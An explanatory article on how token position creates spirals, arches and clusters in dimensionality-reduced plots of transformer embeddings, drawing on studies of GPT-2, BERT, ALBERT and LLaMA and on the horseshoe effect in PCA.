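# How token position can mislead plots of transformer embeddings

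## What do these plots show, and where does position enter them?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It represents each token by a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers and revises that vector layer by layer. Because people can't interpret these numbers directly, researchers project the vectors into two or three dimensions and plot them as points. The plots often contain spirals, rings and clusters. A token's vector depends on its position in the sequence as well as its meaning, and position alone can produce a very orderly shape. Readers who overlook this may assume that such a shape reflects meaning and that nearby points are tokens with related meanings.

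### From a token to a point in a plot

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Suppose "bank" is the 40th token of a passage. The model first looks up "bank" in a table that holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry. This vector is the same whether the passage is about rivers or loans. Models such as GPT-2 and BERT then add another vector that depends only on the token's position, 40. The sum is the token's input vector, $h^{(0)}$.

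Each layer then changes the vector in two steps. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write them as

$$h^{(\ell+0.5)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell)})), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell+0.5)} + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h^{(\ell+0.5)})).$$

LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector (the 2017 original applied it after the addition, not before). FFN is a small network that works on each token separately. MHA, multi-head attention, is the only place where information passes from one token to another. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then computes for token $i$

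$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the query of "bank" matches the key of "river" a few tokens earlier, the value of "river" gets a large weight and "bank" moves towards its riverside sense. In GPT-style models a causal mask removes all later tokens from the sum. BERT has no such mask.

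A *hidden state*, also called a contextual embedding, is the model's vector for one token at one layer. After the first layer, two occurrences of "bank" no longer have the same vector, because their neighbours and positions differ.

Both steps add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so everything in the input vector, including the part for "40th", has a direct route to later layers. But Song and Zhong found that in GPT-2 the average length of the vectors grows more than a hundredfold across the layers, and that the vectors before and after the first layer are nearly orthogonal. They conclude that this direct route cannot fully explain why positional patterns look so similar from layer to layer.

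Running $C$ sequences of $T$ tokens each through the model and keeping one layer gives an array of size $C \times T \times d$, with one $d$-dimensional hidden state $h_{c,t}$ for every sequence $c$ and position $t$. These arrays can be too large to plot in full. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, a post on GPT-2 and LLaMA in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, collected about 5.8 million vectors from several layers in the middle of LLaMA using only 64 passages of text. People therefore plot a selection, such as all tokens of one passage or all occurrences of one word, or they average over all sequences at each position, which leaves $T$ points that differ only by position and chance. Every hidden state has both a $c$ and a $t$, but a plot shows neither unless the points are coloured by it.

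### Why a transformer needs position information

Nothing in the attention formula refers to the order of the tokens. Stack the input vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the rows. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, gives the short proof:

$$\operatorname{Attn}(PX) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PXW_Q W_K^\top X^\top P^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) PXW_V = P\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) P^\top P X W_V = P \operatorname{Attn}(X).$$

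The softmax works row by row, so shuffling before or after it gives the same result. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, shuffled input gives the same output in shuffled order. The feed-forward network preserves this property because it processes each token separately. Without information about position, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would produce the same hidden states for "dog" and for every other word.

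The causal mask is a partial exception because it fixes which tokens come before which. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, notes that the mask gives a direction but no fine measure of distance.

### How models supply it

Vaswani and colleagues added a *positional embedding* to each input vector, a vector of the same length $d$ that marks the token's place. Theirs was fixed in advance. For position $pos$ and $i = 0, 1, \dots, d/2-1$,

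$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}\right).$$

Each sine–cosine pair moves round a circle as the position rises, and Li compares the pairs to clock hands of different speeds. With $d = 8$ there are four hands, which advance by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token and so complete a turn in about 6, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens. The inner product of two such vectors depends only on how far apart the positions are:

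$$PE(m)^\top PE(n) = \sum_i \cos\big((m-n)\,\theta_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}.$$

In the eight-dimensional example, the vectors for neighbouring positions have a cosine similarity of about 0.88, and those for positions ten apart about 0.42. The position vectors therefore already form a smooth curve in the input space before the model processes any text.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT instead use learned positional embeddings, stored in a table with one trainable row per position, up to a maximum length. Vaswani and colleagues tried both versions and got nearly identical results. In a small model (89 million parameters) that Halvdansson trained on simple stories, the learned values at nearby positions became clearly correlated, although nothing in the architecture forces them to. They still varied much less smoothly than sinusoids.

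Adding a positional embedding changes the attention scores in a way that is worth writing out. With $W = W_Q W_K^\top$, and leaving aside the scaling and normalisation, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the first layer becomes

$$(x_i + p_i)\,W\,(x_j + p_j)^\top = x_i W x_j^\top + x_i W p_j^\top + p_i W x_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top.$$

The last term contains no word embeddings, so a head can favour the previous token whatever it is. The values also contain $p_j$, so a token's hidden state includes its own positional embedding plus a weighted mixture of other tokens' positional embeddings.

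ALiBi and RoPE do without the added vector and put position into the attention calculation. In ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed, each head subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(q_i K^\top + m\cdot[-(i-1), \dots, -2, -1, 0]\big).$$

The slope $m$ is a constant that differs from head to head; with eight heads, the slopes are $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \dots, \tfrac1{256}$. For a token ten places back, the steepest head multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by $e^{-5}$, less than one per cent, and the shallowest by about 0.96. Some heads therefore give little weight to tokens more than a few places back, while others can attend across the whole passage.

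RoPE (rotary position embedding), from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to position. For one pair with frequency $\theta$,

$$q_m' = R(m\theta)\,q_m, \quad k_n' = R(n\theta)\,k_n, \quad q_m'^\top k_n' = q_m^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\,k_n,$$

where $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by the angle $\phi$. Each rotated vector depends on its absolute position, but in the inner product only the difference $n-m$ survives. The frequencies usually follow the same geometric pattern as in the sinusoids, now over the dimensions of one head.

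Both methods act in every layer and do not change the values, so, as Press and colleagues point out, a layer's output contains no *explicit* position information. The output can still contain implicit position information, because the hidden states depend on the attention weights, which depend on position. By Li's count of published designs in August 2026, open models of the GPT type have mostly used RoPE since 2022, including LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen3, while BLOOM uses ALiBi and Kimi K3 has no explicit positional scheme in its attention layers. GPT-4's developers have never disclosed which scheme it uses.

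### What the projections optimise

A plot with two or three axes can't show all the information in a hidden state with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the plotting method determines what is left out.

*PCA* (principal component analysis) is a linear projection. It usually starts by subtracting the mean from all vectors, then finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data, the first axis is the unit vector $u$ that maximises $u^\top \Sigma u$. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, notes that among all linear maps to the same number of dimensions, PCA keeps the most variance and allows the best reconstruction of the original vectors. A two-dimensional PCA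 plot discards the lower-variance directions, so two groups of tokens that differ only along the tenth component overlap. Variance is also no guide to importance, because a small difference between vectors can matter a great deal to the model's output while a large one matters little.

*t-SNE* aims to preserve neighbours rather than distances. It converts the distances from each point to all the others into probabilities that are high for near neighbours and fall off quickly, on a scale adjusted to the local density. It computes similar probabilities for the points in the plot, using a curve with a heavier tail, and moves those points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Separating true neighbours increases the divergence a lot, but getting the distance between two remote groups wrong barely affects it. The gaps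 between clusters in a t-SNE plot therefore carry little information. The clusters' sizes are also uninformative because of the local rescaling. t-SNE can also split a continuous band into pieces.

*UMAP* also tries to preserve neighbours. It builds a graph linking each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weights that express how close they are, then builds a comparable structure for the points in the plot and minimises the cross-entropy between the two. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) claim that it "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE, and they are right to qualify the claim. UMAP uses a separate distance scale for each point, as if the data were spread evenly over the underlying surface, which removes real differences in density. It also involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different plots. The experimenters at ICLR Blogposts chose PCA over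 UMAP for their plots of sequence position because, they said, UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to interpret a spiral.

### Three faults that share the name "artefact"

People call a pattern in such a plot an artefact when they think it misleads, but they may mean quite different things by it.

The projection may have created the shape. In some UMAP plots of LLaMA's vectors, the same experimenters found a few outliers far from everything else. One came from a full stop in a recipe and others from vertical bars in a different text, yet the plot placed them at almost the same spot. In the full space, the full stop and one of the bars had a cosine similarity of about 0.08, meaning their directions were almost unrelated, so the cluster was a product of the projection. Checking the plot against the original vectors exposes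 this kind of error.

The shape may also depend on which tokens went into the plot. In the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token of a sequence has a hidden state many times longer than the rest. When experimenters fed LLaMA every vocabulary entry on its own, the vast majority produced the same oversized vector, so the effect isn't specific to the special start marker. If a PCA includes first tokens, they can dominate the axes and squeeze all other points into a blob. Leaving them out, or scaling all vectors to length one, reveals structure among the other points. Each plot is an accurate projection of its own sample, but a reader who doesn't know what the sample was will draw the wrong conclusion from either.

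Misattribution, the main subject of the sections that follow, is a different problem, in which the reader assigns a real shape to the wrong cause. The shape exists in the full space, the projection renders it fairly and the sample is sound. Suppose a plot of one long news article shows the hidden states running along a smooth arc from the first paragraph to the last. If thousands of unrelated articles trace the same arc on average, it has little to do with the story, though a reader could easily take it for the story's development. A *positional artefact* is a pattern that comes from token position but is read as something else, usually meaning. A better projection or a larger sample won't correct this mistake, and may only make the arc cleaner.

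Even people looking for position effects can't always identify their cause easily. When the experimenters averaged LLaMA's hidden states over passages and middle layers, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud of later ones. RoPE might produce this shape, but so might the averaging that attention does over earlier tokens, because its output stabilizes as the number of those tokens grows. The experimenters concluded that they could not tell from the plots alone whether the cause was one, the other or both.

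## Which spirals and clusters have been reported, and how were they read?

Most researchers who have published a spiral from a transformer's vectors recognised it at once as an effect of token position. This was hard to miss because many of them had plotted positional vectors alone, which gives the clearest spirals, or had averaged the vectors until little besides position remained. Mistakes are much easier to make when each point represents an ordinary token and reflects both its position and its content, and the claims that are hardest to judge are about clusters of these tokens.

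### The helix in GPT-2's positional embeddings

The positional embedding table in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 1,024 rows of 768 numbers each. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, credit Adam Scherlis (2022) and Adam Yedidia (2023) with establishing that these rows form a helix. Three principal components capture about 90 per cent of the variance between the rows, so a three-dimensional plot leaves out little of it. The helix runs from the early positions at one end to the late ones at the other.

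This helix can't reflect the meaning of words, because the table contains none. Its shape still depends on which rows are included. Positions 0 and 1,023 lie away from the curve, and the early positions stray from the coil at one end. Without the first 100 rows, PCA finds a more regular helix, and three components explain more of the variance. The early positions apparently lie partly in directions that the later ones don't use.

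Of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford researchers, eight show the same helix. The exception is OpenAI's largest, GPT-2 XL, where the helix is faint. The helices in the Stanford models are shakier and have more loops. In GPT-2 small, the word embeddings lie mostly outside the three dimensions of the helix, so the model can add word and position embeddings with little interference between them.

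### Other models, other curves

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, found that many learned tables look different. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of positional embeddings in several families of models, then averaged the similarities by distance. A helix leaves a recognisable trace in such numbers. If position $t$ sits at $p_t = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; at)$, then

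$$p_s^\top p_t = r^2\cos\big(\omega(s-t)\big) + a^2 st,$$

and the cosine term makes the similarity rise and fall as the positions move apart, with a peak at every full turn. GPT-2 showed such a wave at all sizes.

In OPT, a family of models for general text, only the version with 350 million parameters resembled GPT-2. The 125-million version and the three larger ones, up to 6.7 billion, lacked the periodic structure. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the similarities oscillated at 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but at 6.7 billion they came closer to a simple decline with distance. Size alone can't explain these differences, because at 125 million parameters Galactica has the periodic structure and OPT doesn't.

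Training data also seems to matter. CodeParrot has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, and the wave in its 110-million-parameter version differs from that in the similarly sized GPT-2. Luo and Love also examined 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained only on neuroscience articles. In these models, the similarity fell weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and then returned to zero.

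These are similarity measurements, not PCA plots, so "no helix" is an inference. A steady decline in similarity with distance rules out several regular turns, but a single arc would also produce one. Luo and Love wonder whether GPT-2's strong oscillations are artefacts, meaning a flaw of training rather than a misread plot. They leave open the possibility that the oscillations help the model tell distant positions apart.

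BERT's table is spread over more dimensions than GPT-2's. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, ran PCA on the positional embeddings of twelve models, four versions of BERT and eight of its compact relative ALBERT, and separately on their word embeddings. Five rows of their results give the pattern, with the fixed sinusoids of the original transformer for comparison:

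| Model | Positions: variance in top 3 components | Positions: variance in top 10 | Positions: components for half the variance | Words: variance in top 10 | Words: components for half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoids | 28% | 52% | 10 | – | – |
| albert-base-v2 | 44% | 100% | 4 | 21% | 39 |
| albert-xxlarge-v2 | 29% | 72% | 6 | 18% | 39 |
| bert-base-uncased | 25% | 62% | 8 | 12% | 185 |
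| bert-large-uncased | 23% | 53% | 10 | 10% | 238 |

Position takes up far fewer dimensions than vocabulary in every model, but in the four BERT models the top three components capture only 23 to 28 per cent of the positional variance. A three-dimensional plot would therefore miss about three quarters of the variance in BERT's position table, though it would show nearly all of it in GPT-2's.

In the ALBERT models, the leading components come in pairs that rise and fall like a sine and a cosine. For albert-base-v2, the dominant frequencies are 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. A scatter plot of the two leading components shows a single, almost complete circle, while plots of other pairs go round several times. The same table can therefore look like a ring or a tight coil, depending on which pair is plotted.

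Positions 0 and 511 lie off the circle, and Wennberg and Henter explain this convincingly. In training, position 0 always holds the special token that marks the start of the input, and position 511 always holds the one that marks the end. Adding any vector $v$ to the positional embedding at 0 and subtracting it from the word embedding of the start token would leave their sum unchanged. The locations of these two positional embeddings are therefore largely arbitrary, and outliers of this kind need no interpretation.

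### Spirals in averaged hidden states

The tables describe only the input. Song and Zhong followed position into deeper layers by averaging GPT-2's hidden states at each position over 6,400 sequences and running PCA on these positional means. They found a continuous, often spiral curve in layer after layer, although it can collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers, and BERT's positional means vary at higher frequencies. Song and Zhong had good grounds for reading the spiral as positional, since the averaging removes most of what distinguishes one text from another.

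Song and Zhong also averaged over positions to get one mean per sequence, and these means formed clusters. On web pages, GPT-2's sequence means had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. They read the clusters as documents or topics, which is plausible because sequences from the same document fell together. The contrast was weaker for Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, with averages of 0.60 within a cluster and 0.47 between clusters, and it varied widely between layers.

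Ning and colleagues used passages of old books from Project Gutenberg, 128 of 1,024 tokens each for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 tokens each for LLaMA. To plot position, they scaled the hidden states to length one, averaged them over passages and middle layers, reduced the averages to six principal components and drew all 15 pairs. GPT-2's positions traced an orderly curve in every pair, so the team concluded that the shape extends over many dimensions. That conclusion is fair, although a visible curve in the sixth component need not account for much variance. LLaMA's tail and cloud appeared only in pairs that included an early component. The later components showed a fairly uniform cloud with no clear order.

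Two details make these plots harder to compare with others. The experimenters ran PCA without first subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place, so the leading axis may largely reflect a direction that all the vectors share. They also say they used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but they number its blocks from 0 to 11, which matches the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small rather than the 36 of GPT-2 Large. If they did use the larger model, the "middle" blocks 2 to 8 are in its first quarter.

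Some of the experimenters' clusters reflected which type of component had produced the vectors, rather than token position or meaning. They recorded the output of each attention and feed-forward component before the model added it to the hidden state. In the middle layers of both models, the attention outputs occupied one region of the plot and the feed-forward outputs another. The experimenters knew of no earlier report of this split. It appeared both in PCA plots of averages and in UMAP plots of 500,000 individual vectors, so averaging can't have created it. Someone who plotted both kinds of output together without labels might well look for a difference in topic to explain the split.

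When the experimenters plotted all layers together, the hidden states also separated by depth, moving steadily from one layer to the next, and GPT-2's positional wave reappeared within each layer. The first token is an outlier only in the middle layers, because its vector becomes very long after the first few layers and shrinks again in the last ones. RoPE gives LLaMA no simple label for position 0, so the experimenters suspect that the model has learned a more complicated way to detect it.

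### Spirals and clumps in BERT's attention heads

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, plotted queries and keys instead of hidden states. Their interactive tool puts all the queries and keys of one attention head into a single plot, so that a query should appear near the keys it attends to. Two adjustments make this work without changing the attention weights. Shifting every key by the same vector $a$ gives

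$$q^\top(k_j + a) = q^\top k_j + q^\top a,$$

and the extra term, which is the same for all $j$, cancels in the softmax. Multiplying all queries by a constant and dividing all keys by it leaves the products unchanged. The resulting distances were a good guide to the attention scores, with a mean rank correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2. The tool then projects the vectors with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA.

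Several heads in BERT's layer 3 produced spirals. Yeh and colleagues coloured the points for one of these, head 9, by position in the sentence and saw that position increased from the outside of the spiral to the inside. They also found in individual sentences that tokens attended to the next token. This fits the spiral, since each query lies close to the key one place further along.

Plots of other heads had small clumps. Colours that repeat every five positions showed that these clumps also reflected token position, often more closely than the spirals did. Clumps are probably more misleading than spirals, because a spiral looks like a sequence, while a reader without the colours could easily mistake clumps for groups of related words.

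Yeh and colleagues add that the spiral reflects the ordering vectors at the input, which they describe as trigonometric functions on a helix-like curve. The original transformer used such functions, but BERT's positional embeddings are learned. The link may still hold, since other learned tables contain rotations. But their 200 sentences yielded about 10,000 queries and keys combined, or roughly 25 tokens per sentence, a small part of BERT's 512 positions. If BERT resembles albert-base-v2, its slowest rotation would barely curve over 25 positions, while a 49-turn component would complete more than two turns. The spiral's turns would then have to come from the faster components, the head's own weights or the projection.

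Three of the four experts who saw the tool noticed the shapes immediately and wanted to know how much of the structure came purely from position. They suggested altering or removing the positional embeddings and drawing the plots again. Yeh and colleagues mention this suggestion but don't report trying it. The fourth expert worried about the distortion that t-SNE and UMAP introduce, and asked how to tell whether a plot can be trusted.

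Some heads group tokens by meaning. In layer 2, head 6, words with related meanings lie together in one large group. Searching for a word in the tool helps distinguish such heads from positional ones, because the word's occurrences tend to gather in a few places in a semantic head and scatter across the plot in a positional one.

Yeh and colleagues ran BERT on an entailment test, in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In layer 8, head 9, the points formed a stack of bands, with tokens from the start of the text on top and tokens from the end below them in reverse order. Most attention went to the start, middle and end of the text. Yeh and colleagues suggest that heads of this kind find the midpoint to tell the two sentences apart. The bands follow position, but they appeared only with this dataset, so position can't be the whole explanation.

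### Clusters and manifolds among ordinary tokens

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked why models such as BERT work well even though most of their contextual embeddings seem to fall within a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. They argue that the vectors are more evenly spread than the cone suggests if one looks at their finer structure. There they identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, meaning curved lines or sheets.

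Later researchers have treated this structure as a general property of contextual embeddings. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on how many dimensions such embeddings occupy locally, cites Cai and colleagues for the clusters and manifolds. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) argue that because contextual embeddings cluster, measuring their spread locally can be more accurate than measuring it globally, and they propose correcting each cluster separately. If some clusters contain tokens from the same positions rather than tokens with related meanings, this will partly correct for position.

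Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, repeated part of the work with a new measure. Isotropy means that the variance is equal in all directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th of $n$ principal components. Their definition then simplifies to

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{n-1},$$

where $k$ is roughly the number of dimensions that the data use evenly. For two dimensions with variances 3 and 1, $k = 16/10 = 1.6$. A perfectly even cloud scores 1 and a straight line scores 0.

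Rudman and colleagues recreated Cai and colleagues' setup with text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and scored the isotropy of every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. All the scores were below 0.18, which corresponds to evenly using fewer than about 140 of 768 dimensions. For GPT and GPT-2, the number was no more than about one. They found no significant decrease in isotropy with depth, whereas Cai and colleagues had concluded that early layers are more isotropic than deep ones.

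They attributed the disagreement to the older measure, the average cosine similarity of random pairs, which depends heavily on the mean of the data. If all vectors share an offset three times as long as their typical deviation from it, their average cosine similarity is about $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. Subtracting the offset lowers the average to about zero without changing the shape of the cloud. This matters in practice because GPT-2's mean vector on WikiText-2 has entries from about −32 to 198. Sampling also adds noise, and earlier studies used as few as 1,000 pairs, compared with 250,000 in the replication.

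The criticism of the cone is persuasive, but the replication can't show what the manifolds consist of. Rudman and colleagues stress that isotropy isn't the same as geometry, since a ball and a cube both have an isotropy score of 1. A spiral of positions and a spiral of topics would also get the same score if their variances matched. Subtracting the overall average removes the cone but leaves the differences between positions, along with any curve they form.

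Position could also account for some of the low scores and for an isolated cluster. If one vector in a thousand is fifty times as long as the others, it contributes about 71 per cent of the total squared length ($2500/3499$). GPT-2's oversized first tokens could have this effect and also form their own cluster, whatever words they represent. Replotting Cai and colleagues' vectors without first tokens and with the positional means subtracted would show how many of the clusters and manifolds remain.

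## Why does position trace a curve instead of a straight line?

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the direction from one positional mean to the next usually changes along the sequence, so PCA draws the means as a curve. They would lie on a straight line only if every step had the same direction, including the steps from token 1 to token 2 and from token 500 to token 501. A model could produce such a line by encoding position as a single number, with each token a fixed step further along one direction in its vector space.

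Three positions are enough to show the curve. Suppose they lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that the two steps between them have length 1 and are at right angles. PCA's first axis runs from one end to the other, and the points' coordinates on it are −0.71, 0 and 0.71. On the second axis their coordinates are −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24, so the points form an arch, with the middle one on one side and both ends on the other. If the same two steps followed a straight line, the ends would be 2 units apart. Here they are only 1.41 apart, so the middle point can't lie on the line between them.

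### How similar neighbours produce slow cosines

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $T$ positional means. Their Gram matrix is $G = XX^\top$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and unit eigenvectors $u_k$. The coordinate of position $t$ on the $k$-th principal component is then

$$\mathrm{PC}_k(t) = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,u_k(t).$$

The plot therefore depends only on the inner products between positions, which make up the Gram matrix. Two models with different vectors but the same Gram matrix would give the same plot, apart from mirror images.

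The leading eigenvector is the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_{s,t} G_{st}\,u_s u_t$. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, the entries of $G$ near the diagonal are large and positive, so the sum grows when neighbouring entries of $u$ have the same sign and similar values. But the positional means sum to zero, and so must the entries of $u$, so $u$ cannot be positive throughout. Instead, it usually changes sign once, gradually, like half a cosine wave. The next eigenvector must be at right angles to the first, and the slowest wave that meets this condition changes sign twice. The one after that changes sign three times.

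If the similarity between two positions depends only on their distance and the sequence closes into a loop, the eigenvectors are exactly sines and cosines. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a grid, where the statistics are the same at every site. A text has a beginning and an end, so the eigenvectors for token positions are only approximately sines and cosines, and the approximation is worse near the ends.

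### The arch

Let $x$ run from 0 at the first position to $\pi$ at the last. Apart from their sizes, the two leading components are then

$$\mathrm{PC1} = \cos x, \qquad \mathrm{PC2} = \cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1,$$

so PC2 equals $2\,\mathrm{PC1}^2 - 1$ and the plot is a parabola. The first position lies at (1, 1), the middle one at (0, −1) and the last at (−1, 1). Nothing in the data repeats. PC2 returns to its starting value only because it must be at right angles to PC1. This is the arch effect. Someone who takes the second axis for a property of the text might conclude that an article's ending returns to the theme of its opening, although these are the two parts whose vectors differ most.

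Later components can mislead in other ways. PC3 is $\cos 3x = 4\cos^3 x - 3\cos x$, so plotting it against PC1 gives an S-shaped curve. Plotting it against PC2 gives a curve that crosses itself at (0.5, 0), which it reaches at both $x = \pi/6$ and $x = 5\pi/6$. In a passage of 600 tokens, tokens 100 and 500 would therefore appear at the same point. Curves traced by two cosines of different frequencies, like these, are called Lissajous curves.

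### The same curves in random walks, votes and genes

A path doesn't need any simple structure to produce them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, wanted to know how much one can learn from PCA plots of a network's weights during training. For comparison they took a random walk, which adds an independent random step each time. With many more dimensions than steps, nearly all the steps are at right angles to one another, as in the three-point example. For a walk of $n$ steps they derived

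$$\mathrm{PC}_k(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{share of variance} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first three components account for about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance, or 83 per cent together. Every step here goes in a new direction, so the data are not basically three-dimensional, though people often read such a figure that way. The curves from a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. They kept their general shape with only 1,000 dimensions and uneven noise, which is closer to GPT-2's case of 1,024 positions in 768 dimensions.

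Song and Zhong report the *stable rank* of the positional means, which is their total variance divided by the variance of the first component. For a long random walk it is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the first component has about 61 per cent of the variance. For GPT-2 it is about 1.9 in most layers, so the first component has only about 53 per cent. The dominance of one component in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence of a specially designed code.

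The curves change if the walk has a constant drift or is pulled back towards the origin. With a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and changes almost linearly with time, while the others behave as before. The training path of ResNet-50, an image classifier, resembled this kind of walk. If each step instead includes a pull towards the origin, the walk settles at a fixed distance from it, and its position eventually stops depending on where it was earlier. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a pull of 10 per cent per step made the curves unrecognisable over 1,000 steps. A clean arch therefore requires similarity to fade over a good part of the sequence rather than within a few tokens.

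Statisticians knew about the arch long before transformers existed. Archaeologists saw it when they tried to put finds in chronological order, and ecologists saw it when they compared sites along a slope or a shore. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) analyses it using the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. The paper uses multidimensional scaling, a method related to PCA that starts from pairwise distances.

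Their model places the legislators at equal intervals on a line from left to right, and each bill divides them at a random point. Each legislator differs from the previous one on a few bills, and the next legislator differs from that one on other bills, because each bill divides the line only once. In the space of votes, the steps from one legislator to the next are therefore at right angles to each other, so the legislators trace a curve even though political opinion in the model has only one dimension.

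Diaconis and colleagues then assumed that only the distances between similar legislators are reliable, and replaced each distance $d$ by $1 - e^{-d}$, which levels off for distant pairs. With $x$ now running from 0 to 1, the leading components are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The sine peaks at about $x = 0.93$ and then falls slightly, so the ends of the curve bend inwards like a horseshoe's. They stress that the second component is not a quadratic function of the first, "as is sometimes claimed". The claim holds for the pure cosines of the random walk, so whether the plot is an exact parabola depends on how distance levels off. With accurate distances between all pairs, the method would have recovered the straight line.

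The actual votes formed two horseshoes, one per party. The first component separated the parties, and the next two traced an order within each. This order largely agreed with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, though it separated some Republicans who had equal ratings but had voted differently. Such a curve can therefore reflect a real order, even if the bend itself has no meaning.

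In genetics, people mistook this bend for evidence of history. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that such patterns also arise when populations simply exchange more genes with near neighbours than with distant ones. Across a surface, the first two components are typically gradients at right angles, and the next ones are saddles and mounds. *Sines of expansion* (2008), a blog post on their paper, points out that the finding makes the maps poor evidence for the migrations but doesn't disprove them. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, built a version of PCA that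 models the similarity between neighbouring places and corrects for it.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with recordings over time. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) describes components that oscillate although the underlying signals don't. A commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), attributes the problem to the fact that PCA finds the directions with the most variance, which need not correspond to the most natural explanation of the data. A cosine-shaped component therefore doesn't by itself show that a transformer has learned a cosine.

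### When the code really does rotate

Some models do have periodic positional codes. In a true rotation, position $t$ has the coordinates

$$(r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t),$$

and the plot is a ring. Both components have the same frequency and, over whole turns, the same variance, $r^2/2$. After $2\pi/\omega$ tokens the vector returns to its starting value. The components of an arch have different frequencies, and in the random-walk case the first has four times the variance of the second. Along an arch the two ends also remain the least similar, while on a ring similarity recovers with every turn.

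A steady drift $at$ along a third direction stretches the ring into a helix. Over $T$ positions, the drift has a variance of about $a^2T^2/12$. If this is greater than $r^2/2$, the ring's variance along each of its two axes, the drift becomes the first component. A plot of PC2 against PC1 then looks like a sine wave, and PC3 against PC2 looks like a ring. If the drift is weaker, the ring appears on the first two axes. If the radius changes while the code stays in one plane, the curve is a spiral.

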